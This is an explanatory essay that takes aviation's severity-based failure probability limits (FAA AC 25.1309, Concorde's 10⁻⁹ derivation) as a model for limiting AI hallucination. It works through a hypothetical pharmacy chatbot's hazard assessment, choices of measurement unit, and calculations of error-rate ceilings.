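# Aviation's severity-based failure limits as a model for limits on AI hallucination

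## How aviation sets allowable failure probabilities by severity

Every large passenger airplane has systems that will fail at some point in its working life. Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, and the limits are stricter for more harmful failures. A fault that gives the pilots a little extra work may occur about once in a thousand flight hours, while one that would bring the airplane down may occur no more than about once in a billion. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves the designs of civil aircraft, sets these limits. Engineers know them mainly from its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

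The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The binding text is section 25.1309 of the federal standards for large ("transport category") airplanes. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule issued that August, set the section's current wording, which states the limits only in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". The numbers engineers quote, such as one in a billion, come from the circular. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel regulation with its own guidance. The FAA matched its classes and probability terms to the European ones, so a manufacturer seeking approval from both agencies works with nearly the same scheme.

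### Failure conditions and severity classes

The limits apply to failure conditions, which the FAA defines as conditions that are caused or partly caused by failures or errors and that directly or indirectly affect the airplane, the people aboard or other people. The definition takes account of the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and outside events such as a bird strike. The term "failure" is narrower and means that a component no longer works as intended, whether it does nothing or does the wrong thing.

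The 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 illustrates the difference between a failure and a failure condition. A thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow an airplane on the runway, opened in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the 2024 rule, investigators found contamination in a control valve together with a short circuit. Those faults were the failures, and the reverser opening in flight was the failure condition. It would have belonged in the same severity class even if different faults had caused it.

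Defining failures this way also helps with complicated equipment. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures can be reduced to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear. An engineer can start to classify these outcomes without tracing every path through the code.

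Failure conditions fall into five severity classes. "No safety effect" covers inconvenience, such as the loss of in-flight entertainment. A minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or gives the crew a task well within their abilities, such as a routine change of flight plan. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins, significantly increases the crew's workload, or causes passengers physical distress and possibly injuries. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the pilots so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely, or causes serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic condition causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The FAA also advises manufacturers to classify as catastrophic, with few exceptions, any condition that would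 prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The severity classification depends heavily on the words "slight", "significant" and "large", which have no numerical definitions. The FAA calls identifying and classifying failure conditions "necessarily qualitative".

During the 2024 rulemaking, commenters disagreed about where to draw the line between hazardous and catastrophic failures. The FAA's proposal had included a note that a "small number" of fatal injuries meant one. Boeing, Airbus and others objected that this was too restrictive, while Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA withdrew the note but kept a small number of deaths in the hazardous class, partly for consistency with Europe. It accepts that manufacturers have drawn the line differently depending on the size of the airplane, the number of people aboard and the size of the fleet. That is somewhat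 at odds with the circular, where two deaths count as "multiple" and therefore as catastrophic.

### The allowed probabilities

Each class has an allowed probability, both in words and as a number. The table condenses the FAA's own.

| Severity class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on occupants and others | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
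| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | Inconvenience | None on workload | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of function or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significant loss of function or safety margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
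| Hazardous | Large loss of function or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or overload that makes their work unreliable | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the airplane | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in 1 billion) |

The verbal terms describe how often a condition is expected over the life of a fleet. The FAA expects a probable condition to occur at least once in the life of each airplane of a given type. A remote condition will not happen to every airplane, but may happen several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may happen a few times in the total life of all airplanes of the type, and an extremely improbable one should not happen in that time.

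If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. A minor condition at its probability limit would occur about 60 times on each airplane. A major condition at its limit would occur about 600 times across the fleet, or less than once per airplane, and a hazardous one about six times across the fleet. A catastrophic condition at its limit would have about a 6 percent chance of occurring at least once in the fleet.

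Each figure is an average probability per flight hour, which is the chance of the failure condition during an average flight divided by that flight's length in hours. For example, if the chance is 5 in 10 million on an average flight of five hours, the figure is 1 in 10 million per flight hour, or 10⁻⁷.

Whether a design passes can depend on how many hours its failure probability is divided by. Some failures matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing, and averaging them over hours of cruising would understate the risk. Suppose a landing system has a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and the average flight lasts ten hours. Dividing by ten gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. In such a case, the FAA has the engineer divide by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the design misses the limit.

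The limits are approximate. Data on how often components fail are seldom precise, so the FAA puts "on the order of" before every figure. In practice, it may accept a result up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The 10⁻³ figure for minor conditions is only for reference. Manufacturers need not calculate or prove it, because the FAA considers that current airplanes meet it through ordinary industry practice.

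### Where one in a billion comes from

In an appendix to the circular, the FAA traces the catastrophic limit to the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority had to decide how to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems. An airplane's systems together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

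To prove that directly, a manufacturer would have had to analyze every hazard on the airplane and add up the probabilities, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate in this calculation resembles an observation, but the one-tenth share attributed to aircraft systems is a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was assumed for convenience. If an airplane had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, all of them would comply, but their combined probability would be three times what the authority intended.

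Accounts differ even on the accident rate. Vertical, an aviation trade magazine, puts it at roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, and a tenth of that is four per ten million. In this account, regulators set the objective at one per ten million because they wanted safety to improve, and dividing that by a hundred also gives 10⁻⁹. The total for systems is a fourfold improvement in the magazine's version, while in the FAA's it matches the share of accidents that systems were already causing. Because the starting points differ so much, 10⁻⁹ looks like a round number that regulators chose with accident data in view, and it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

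The appendix gives no comparable calculation for the hazardous, major and minor limits. According to Vertical, regulators set the limit for the worst outcome, knew that failures at the other end of the scale had no consequences, and used a principle of proportionality to define the classes in between.

### Limits on the use of the numbers

The strictest rule in the scheme is that no single failure may result in a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. Under what the FAA calls fail-safe design, the designer must assume that any one component will fail on any given flight, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. There are narrow exceptions, including one for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not occur. The manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

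A catastrophe must therefore need at least two failures, and they must be independent. Two parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). The multiplication holds only if nothing can disable both at once. A power supply that both parts share could do so, and so could a fire or a design mistake that engineers repeated in each. The FAA accordingly counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. (A separate limit covers failures that nobody notices until a second one makes them dangerous.)

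The probability figures are also limited to hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable". The circular does not formally define the phrase, but the exclusions make it fairly clear that engineers must be able to estimate how often the hazard occurs. They cannot do this for some emergency evacuation equipment, because so many different events can lead to an evacuation. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment. The FAA also removed jammed flight controls from the probability requirement in the 2024 rule, because calculating numerical probabilities for them is not practical. A different section requires the designer to show that the airplane can still fly and land with the jam.

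The FAA treats human error similarly. It does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' mistakes, so specialists judge whether a crew would recognize a problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. For errors in complex software, the manufacturer relies on development assurance, which means specifying, building and checking a system more strictly as the possible outcome gets worse. Despite aviation's reputation for numerical safety targets, its regulators readily drop the numbers where they have no way to estimate them.

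Even where the numerical limits apply, the FAA considers meeting them to be evidence of compliance that may not be enough on its own. A failure condition with a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not count as "extremely improbable" if relevant experience indicates that it can happen. The FAA wants the calculations to supplement engineering and operational judgment, and it says the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

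The values have not changed since Concorde. The FAA's reason is that airplanes built on fail-safe design, with this mixture of judgment and calculation, have remained acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the combined approach but much weaker evidence for the 10⁻⁹ limit alone, since nobody has tested that limit without the rest.

### From Concorde to the 2024 rule

Early airworthiness codes specified what designers had to build. Vertical quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain jamming. Rules like that suited simple, self-contained systems. The automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had far more connections and dependencies, and regulators began to specify a level of safety and leave the designer to demonstrate it. Concorde sped up the change. Its standard had four classes of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and set probabilities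 for all but the last, where only the total of 10⁻⁷ applied. The British authority then adopted the scheme in its general rules, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, with the limit of 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition.

The FAA put probability terms into its regulation in 1970 and first attached numbers to them in September 1982, in the circular *System Design Analysis*. The circular sorted an airplane's functions into non-essential, essential and critical. Failure conditions arising from essential functions had to be "improbable" (10⁻⁵ or less), and those arising from critical functions had to be "extremely improbable" (10⁻⁹ or less). The FAA called these ranges goals and considered them to overlap because probability estimates are inexact.

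The 1970 revision also removed a ban on catastrophic single failures that had been in section 25.1309 since 1965. The FAA acknowledges that the removal was inadvertent. The principle remained in guidance and in separate rules for flight controls and, later, engine installations. The 2024 rule restored it for systems generally.

That rule also added the hazardous class. Before it, the American major class covered failure conditions with allowed probabilities anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The class could include both a condition that made the pilots noticeably busier and one that left them unable to do their work reliably. The FAA argued that splitting it would allow more accurate analysis of highly integrated systems and better distinguish the effects on the crew. Little of this was new to manufacturers, because European regulators had always had the hazardous class, which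 they kept from the British rules, and the FAA had been accepting the split case by case for more than a decade.

A 1982 warning from the FAA is also relevant to AI. The FAA pointed out that a system with a non-essential function, such as displaying engine performance data, might mislead the crew without alerting them, and that engineers might then have to analyze it as though its function were essential. A blank display and a wrong figure are different failure conditions, and the wrong figure can be more dangerous because a pilot may act on it.

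Language models, the programs that generate the text in AI chatbots, can mislead people in much the same way. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its source material does not support. It may be a wrong date in a quiz answer or a wrong dose in a medical answer, and the reader often has no sign that anything is wrong. Aviation sets the lowest allowable rates for the failure conditions with the worst outcomes. Could a regulator, a buyer or a developer limit hallucinations in medicine, law and education in the same way, and then show that a model meets those limits?

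## Defining the failure and classing its outcomes

Anyone who sets a limit on AI hallucination first has to define what counts as a hallucination and what the percentage is a share of. Otherwise, under a rule that allowed "no more than 1 percent hallucinations," two laboratories could test the same model properly and still disagree on whether it passed, because they had counted different things. Under aviation's approach, whoever sets the limit also has to say what harm it should prevent, which is probably harder.

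### False statements and unsupported statements

Suppose a pharmacy asks a language model to summarize an old painkiller leaflet. The leaflet lists a maximum of six tablets a day, but current guidance has lowered it to four. If the model writes "six", the summary matches the leaflet but gives customers a false and dangerous limit. "Four" would be correct, but nothing in the leaflet supports it, so a checker who has only the leaflet would flag it and accept "six".

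*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "in-context" hallucinations, which the supplied documents do not support, from "in-parameter" ones, which do not match what the model learned in training. It excludes errors that come from stale training data, faulty reasoning or a search that fetched the wrong document. These exclusions suit research into what went wrong inside a model, but they suit a safety limit less well because an outdated dose can harm a patient as much as an invented one.

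There is also a difference between a claim that the source contradicts and one that it merely fails to support. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined answers from eight systems for legal questions. Each system pairs a retriever, which looks up relevant passages of law, with a language model that writes an answer from them. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, one system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 5.6 percent of claims. Counting only contradicted claims, the rate was 1.5 percent. (The stricter figures need some caution. For another GPT-5 system, on civil law, the strict rate was 6.1 percent and the broad one 1.2 percent, which can't happen if every contradicted claim is also an unsupported one.)

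Some claims can't be confirmed or refuted. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) evaluated 85,022 claims, of which 5,540 were hallucinations and 2,189 had too little evidence for a verdict. The hallucination rate is 6.5 percent if the unverifiable claims count as acceptable and 9.1 percent if they count as hallucinations.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares four versions of a system that answers questions about heart disease. Even for the best version, only 50.6 percent of the claims that the checker flagged were true hallucinations. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have overstated the number of hallucinations about twofold.

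### Claims, answers and documents

The choice of unit can change the figure far more than any of this. In the data from Das and colleagues, GPT-5 with a retriever called BM25 hallucinated in 1.5 percent of its claims about the GDPR, but 20.1 percent of its answers contained at least one hallucination. The average answer contained 17.9 claims, and each was another chance to go wrong. If errors struck claims independently, the expected share of faulty answers would be:

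1 − (1 − 0.015)^17.9 ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent

The actual share is a little lower because errors cluster. Half of the 30 faulty answers contained more than one unsupported claim. By the same arithmetic, a legal memo with 200 claims would have about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination. A seller could therefore advertise 1.5 percent and a critic could quote 95 percent for the same system.

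Counting faulty answers also hides how many hallucinations each one contains. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports on three AI tools that answered questions about supplied documents. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated in 40 percent of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's contained 1.5. The test was tiny, with 15 answers from ChatGPT and ten from Gemini, so it is better evidence about the measure than about the tools. A developer could also lower the per-answer rate by making the model write shorter answers, without making any claim more reliable.

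The right unit depends on the purpose. The answer is probably the natural unit for a pharmacy customer who asks one question and acts on the reply. A lawyer who files a 30-page brief has more reason to care about the document as a whole.

### The fault and the failure condition

All of these counts give a wrong postal code the same weight as a wrong dose. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses 5,767 answers from older models. Human labellers had marked each hallucinated passage as evident or subtle, and as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition. The analysis discards these labels and counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage, which gives a rate of 29.6 percent.

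Aviation sets its limits on failure conditions rather than on the faults that cause them. A hallucination is more like a fault, such as the contaminated valve in the Lauda Air crash, than a failure condition, such as the thrust reverser opening in flight. A chatbot might falsely state that "the maximum dose is eight grams a day". A pharmacology student may recognize the error, while a customer with a bad toothache may follow the advice for three days. The fault is the same in both cases. The failure condition is that a customer takes a dangerous overdose on the chatbot's advice, and aviation would assign the severity to that condition.

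Different faults can lead to the same overdose. The model may have invented the figure, the retriever may have fetched the leaflet for another medicine, or a clerk may have mistyped the database entry. An assessor can class the outcome without knowing which fault caused it, as with the thrust reverser.

A regulator therefore can't give all of medicine a single tier. A tier based on the worst outcome in the field would require a chatbot to be nearly perfect even when giving a pharmacy's closing time, while one based on the typical outcome would be far too loose for drug doses. A field that looks harmless can also contain dangerous failure conditions. A homework helper does little damage if it gets a treaty's date wrong, but it might also tell a child that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix.

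In aviation, too, whether regulations require a system does not determine how much harm its failure can do. According to the FAA, some required equipment, such as position lights and public address systems, may have only minor failure conditions, while autoflight systems, which are not required, may have catastrophic ones.

### A hazard assessment for a pharmacy chatbot

A manufacturer finds and classes failure conditions through what the FAA calls a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list everything the system is supposed to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They consider the effects on the airplane, the crew, the occupants and other people, then look for circumstances that would make those effects better or worse. They do the assessment early and update it as the design develops.

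The same method works, at least in theory, for a hypothetical chatbot on a pharmacy's public website. The chatbot has four functions, and the table gives one failure condition for each.

| Function | Failure condition | Likely effect | Severity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give opening hours | A customer arrives when the pharmacy is closed | Wasted trip | No safety effect |
| Describe common side effects | A customer expects headaches from a tablet that usually causes nausea | Worry, or discomfort the customer did not expect | Minor |
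| Check whether medicines interact | A customer adds ibuprofen to the blood thinner warfarin | Possible serious or fatal bleeding | Hazardous |
| State the maximum dose | A customer takes double the safe amount of acetaminophen for several days | Possible fatal liver damage | Hazardous |

The wrong opening hours are usually a trivial error, but a failure condition includes the surrounding circumstances. A customer might be looking for the only pharmacy open on a Sunday night because their asthma inhaler has run out. The FAA wants engineers to consider a combination of aggravating factors only if they expect the factors to occur together, and a pharmacy surely should expect this combination. The assessor would add a separate failure condition, "a customer cannot get an urgent medicine in time", and class it as hazardous.

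The side-effect answer is minor because the customer suffers some discomfort and perhaps phones the pharmacist. The same kind of error could be more serious with another medicine. If the chatbot said that a sedating allergy tablet does not cause drowsiness, a customer might drive after taking it and kill someone. Such errors need their own entries too, so the assessment soon has many more than four rows.

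For interactions, the class depends on the medicines. An interaction that makes someone dizzy for an afternoon would be major, whereas taking warfarin with ibuprofen can cause fatal bleeding. If the developer can't reliably separate the two kinds of question, the cautious choice is to hold the whole function to the hazardous standard.

The wrong maximum dose is hazardous because it may seriously injure or kill one person. In aviation, a crew's ability to notice a problem can count as an alleviating factor, but only if the crew can detect it and respond in time. A customer who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose presumably doesn't know it, so their own judgment is a weak reason for a lower class. The printed label is a better safeguard because it gives the maximum dose independently, but the question suggests that the customer has lost the packet or hasn't read it. The case for a lower class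 would be stronger if the user were a pharmacist, who would probably recognize the figure as wrong.

The FAA also tells engineers to examine functions together, because failures that are minor or major on their own may be hazardous or worse in combination. Suppose the chatbot misses the interaction with warfarin, and two days later the customer asks about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the chatbot calls them a harmless side effect, it takes away the customer's best warning, even though a mistake in that function would be the least severe of its medical failures on its own.

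Repeated errors are harder to class. A model can give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks, and in aviation two deaths are enough to make a failure condition catastrophic. One could reply that a design fault can also repeat across a fleet of airplanes, yet aviation classes the outcome of a single flight and accounts for repeats in the rate. By that reasoning, each customer is a separate flight and the wrong dose stays hazardous. Aviation doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so if a regulator applied that rule and classed the repeated wrong dose as catastrophic, a chatbot with no independent check on its doses would be unacceptable however rarely it erred.

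### Harms outside the aviation scale

The aviation classes cover injury, safety margins and the crew's workload. The definitions of minor and major also allow for "an effect of similar severity", but those of hazardous and catastrophic do not. If these definitions are read literally, harm to someone's money, freedom or understanding cannot rank above major, and most such harm would count as "inconvenience".

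If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that insurance will cover a $4,000 treatment, nobody is hurt in the FAA's sense. Yet the bill may annoy one household and force another out of its home. Loss of liberty fits the scale even less well. A detainee who relies on a wrong appeal deadline may spend six more months locked up without physical injury. Most people would consider that worse than a broken wrist, which the scale could place in the major class.

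A false belief may never lead to an event that can be classed. A student who learns the wrong date for a treaty might correct it the next week or believe it for life, and the error may never matter. One workable approach is to class a false belief by what people will foreseeably do because of it. A wrong election date would then rank well above a wrong treaty date, since a voter who misses the election cannot vote in it later. But this approach does not account for the view, which many teachers would hold, that being taught something false is a harm in itself.

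The scale also doesn't add up small harms. If an error wastes ten minutes for each of a million people, the total is about 167,000 hours, or 19 years. Each person has suffered only an inconvenience, so the failure condition is classed as having no safety effect and has no limit.

A scale for non-physical harm would need concrete reference points for each kind of loss, such as days of detention or a financial loss as a share of income. It would also need to account for whether the person can recover the loss and how many people are affected. Finally, it would need a way to compare kinds of harm, so that "hazardous" means roughly the same for money as for health. Such a comparison may be too ambitious. Separate scales for health, money and liberty, with only loosely matched levels, would be easier to defend.

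Technical expertise can't settle these comparisons. Commenters on the 2024 aviation rule disagreed about whether one death was catastrophic, but they were all counting deaths. For AI hallucination, drug regulators, courts, consumer agencies and school authorities would have to agree on a scheme with the patients, defendants and students who would bear the losses. Developers know best how their systems fail, but they benefit whenever a failure is classed as less severe, so they shouldn't make the final decision.

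### Why a model has no fixed rate

Even with the failure defined and classed, a model has no single hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family hallucinated in about 1 percent of claims on LongFact, a test built on well-documented topics. On their own test, which asks for cited answers about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, GPT-5 averaged 71.8 percent. That average combines programming errors counted per answer with other errors counted per claim. They designed the test to be hard, so the higher figure is no better a guide to everyday use than the lower one.

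The hallucination rate also depends on the model's version and tools. On the same test, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8 percent, 13 points below GPT-5. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 60.0 to 30.2 percent when it could search the web. Rates rose in later turns of a conversation, except in programming, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

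A tester can't assume that a change that helps one model will help another. Das and colleagues found that replacing BM25, which matches keywords, with E5, which matches meaning, raised GPT-5's error rate on civil law from 8.3 to 22.0 percent of answers. The same replacement lowered the older GPT-4's rate from 15.5 to 9.5 percent. The rate also depended on the questions. When a legal expert wrote a new set on civil law, the rate for GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent. A buyer relying on the first figure would have expected about a quarter of the errors that GPT-5 made on the new questions.

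Small changes in wording can also matter. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice medical questions. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median score from 86 to 80 percent. An automated attacker then reworked questions that the models had answered correctly, using distracting stories, misleading hints and other tricks over as many as five rounds, and 94 percent of the correct answers became wrong. Real patients don't search systematically for wording that will make a model fail, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to a rate they would encounter in a pharmacy. It also comes from older models, such as OpenAI's o3.

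Newer models are also less consistent than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly. When a family counted as passed only if the model repeatedly got all four variants right, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

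Part of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97 percent likely to be right will all be right only about 89 percent of the time. The scores don't apply to a pharmacy, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone. The method is more useful here than the scores, because a tester who asks the chatbot for a maximum dose once, in one wording, learns little about what it will tell the next customer.

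Defenders of numerical limits have a good reply to all this, which is that ordinary software has no fixed failure rate either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and for any given input it produces either a right or a wrong output. Failures look random only because the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is:

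1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Suppose the chatbot answers 100 dose questions an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The chance of at least one wrong dose in an hour is 9.5 percent. If a new group of customers asks harder questions and the chatbot gets one in 100 wrong, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though the software hasn't changed.

A failure rate that depends on its inputs can still be meaningful, as long as someone states the inputs. But the comparison with aviation offers limited reassurance, because aviation relies on development assurance instead of failure rates for complex software. Butler and Finelli also assume that p is constant, and note that the analysis is harder if it isn't. For a public chatbot, p could change whenever the model is updated or the mix of users changes. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and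 a wrong answer another.

The FAA requires that the conditions physical equipment meets in service be no more severe than those for which it qualified. An engineer can check this because temperature and vibration have units. The difficulty of a customer's question has no comparable unit, so the pharmacy would have to describe its operating profile in words and samples. The description would cover the mix of questions, who asks them and how they phrase them, the model version, and the documents the model searches. A failure rate measured on carefully worded questions from pharmacists would not apply to a customer who types "can i take 2 more".

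## Working back from tolerable harm to a ceiling

Once the pharmacy has described its operating profile, a tester can estimate how often the chatbot states a wrong maximum dose, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Aviation regulators started with a tolerable rate of severe accidents and worked back to a share for each failure condition. A regulator could use the same method to set a ceiling for the chatbot, which is the highest hallucination rate allowed for a given failure condition. The regulator would first have to choose an exposure unit, the unit against which errors are counted.

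### Why hours fit a chatbot badly

An airplane's systems work throughout a flight, so flight hours are a sensible measure of the time in which they could fail. A chatbot poses a risk only when someone reads an answer, and the number of answers in an hour depends on how many people are asking.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gets one dose in 100,000 wrong and answers 100 dose questions an hour. It then gives a wrong dose about once in 1,000 hours. If traffic rises tenfold, it gives one about every 100 hours, although the risk to each customer is the same. The developer could get back under an hourly limit by slowing the chatbot down, without making any customer safer.

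Hourly limits are also very hard for fast systems to meet. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, considers software that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To meet aviation's loosest limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, the software would need an accuracy of 0.99999997.

For the pharmacy, the answer therefore remains the better unit. The arithmetic that turned a rate per claim into a rate per answer also works for a run of answers. If each has an independent probability p of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in n answers is:

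1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent per answer, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 18 percent. To keep that chance down to 1 percent, the rate per answer would have to be about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. When the rate per answer is very small, multiplying it by the number of answers gives nearly the same result as the exact calculation.

### Per-use limits in industrial safety

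Engineers outside aviation already use limits of this kind. The international standard IEC 61508 covers automatic protection systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. (The second edition is current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.) The standard has four "safety integrity levels", with separate limits for systems a plant rarely needs and those it needs often or all the time. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the highest acceptable failure rates.

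| Safety integrity level | Failures per use, if needed at most once a year | Failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

Allowing one failure in ten uses makes sense for a safety device that the plant hardly ever needs. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the standard body's explanation that, for a rarely used system, the hazard rate equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on each demand. If a plant needs its valve once a year (8,760 hours) and the valve fails one time in ten, the hazard occurs about once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the hourly limit for level 1. The two columns of the table therefore roughly agree at one use a year.

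The per-use and hourly limits do not agree for a busy chatbot. At 100 dose questions an hour, even the strictest per-use limit would permit a wrong dose every 100 hours. According to NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, the process-industry version of the standard classes a system that acts only on demand, but more than once a year, as "high-demand mode". A chatbot would fall into that group, so an hourly limit would apply again.

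An individual customer who asks the chatbot about one dose a year uses it about as rarely as the plant uses its valve, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per use would give that customer a one in 10,000 chance each year of reading a wrong dose. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a wrong dose leads to harm.

### A ceiling for wrong doses

Let B be the tolerated rate of serious harm per answer, where serious harm means death or an injury that needs hospital treatment. Let N be the number of failure conditions that share this budget. A hallucination does serious harm only if the customer fails to notice it (probability u), then acts on it (a), and then suffers serious harm as a result (s). Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened. The FAA has engineers use conditional probabilities in the same way when a failure condition needs a sequence of events. The ceiling is then:

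B ÷ (N × u × a × s)

Suppose a regulator tolerates serious harm once in ten million dose answers, so that B is 10⁻⁷. One such answer could cause any of ten hazardous failure conditions, for example because it gives too high a daily maximum, an adult's dose for a child, or too short a gap between tablets. Suppose also that customers miss 30 percent of wrong daily maximums, that half of those who miss the error act on it, and that 1 percent of those who act come to serious harm. The ceiling for a wrong daily maximum is:

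10⁻⁷ ÷ (10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶

That is about one wrong daily maximum in 150,000 dose answers. All five inputs are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to replace them. The ceiling is much higher than the tolerable rate of serious harm because, with these inputs, only about one wrong dose in 670 leads to serious harm.

### Uncertainty in the inputs

The table shows how the ceiling changes if one input is wrong by a factor of ten and the rest are right. The inputs u and a are probabilities, so they are capped at 1.

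| Input | Value used | Ceiling if the true value is ten times lower | Ceiling if it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, tolerated harm per answer | 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| N, conditions sharing the budget | 10 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| u, error goes unnoticed | 0.3 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ (u = 1) |
| a, customer acts on it | 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ (a = 1) |
| s, serious harm follows | 0.01 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

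If all five inputs were ten times too lenient, the chatbot could get two doses in three wrong and still comply. If all five were ten times too strict, the ceiling would be one in a billion. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction. If they are independent, five tenfold uncertainties combine to about 170-fold in each direction (√5 ≈ 2.2 powers of ten), which leaves a range from roughly one in 26 million to one in 900. The FAA tolerates errors of only a factor of two or three.

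If a manufacturer can't validate an assumption that matters to the result, the FAA wants either extra conservatism or evidence that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. The wrong-dose ceiling clearly doesn't hold under that uncertainty, which leaves only extra conservatism.

If the regulator makes the most conservative assumption about both human factors, that every customer misses the error and acts on it, the ceiling tightens only from 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, less than a factor of seven. This assumption would also suit the FAA's view that nobody can yet put a probability on crew errors. By contrast, the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. Borrowing the HSE's figure for u would be a mistake, because those operators have training and an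 alarm to alert them, and a customer reading a wrong dose has neither.

The same approach works badly for s, because setting it to 1 would treat every overdose as a medical emergency and lower the ceiling by another factor of a hundred. Toxicologists could probably narrow s a good deal, but they would need to know how large the chatbot's errors are, since a wrong dose could be half a tablet too many or ten tablets too many.

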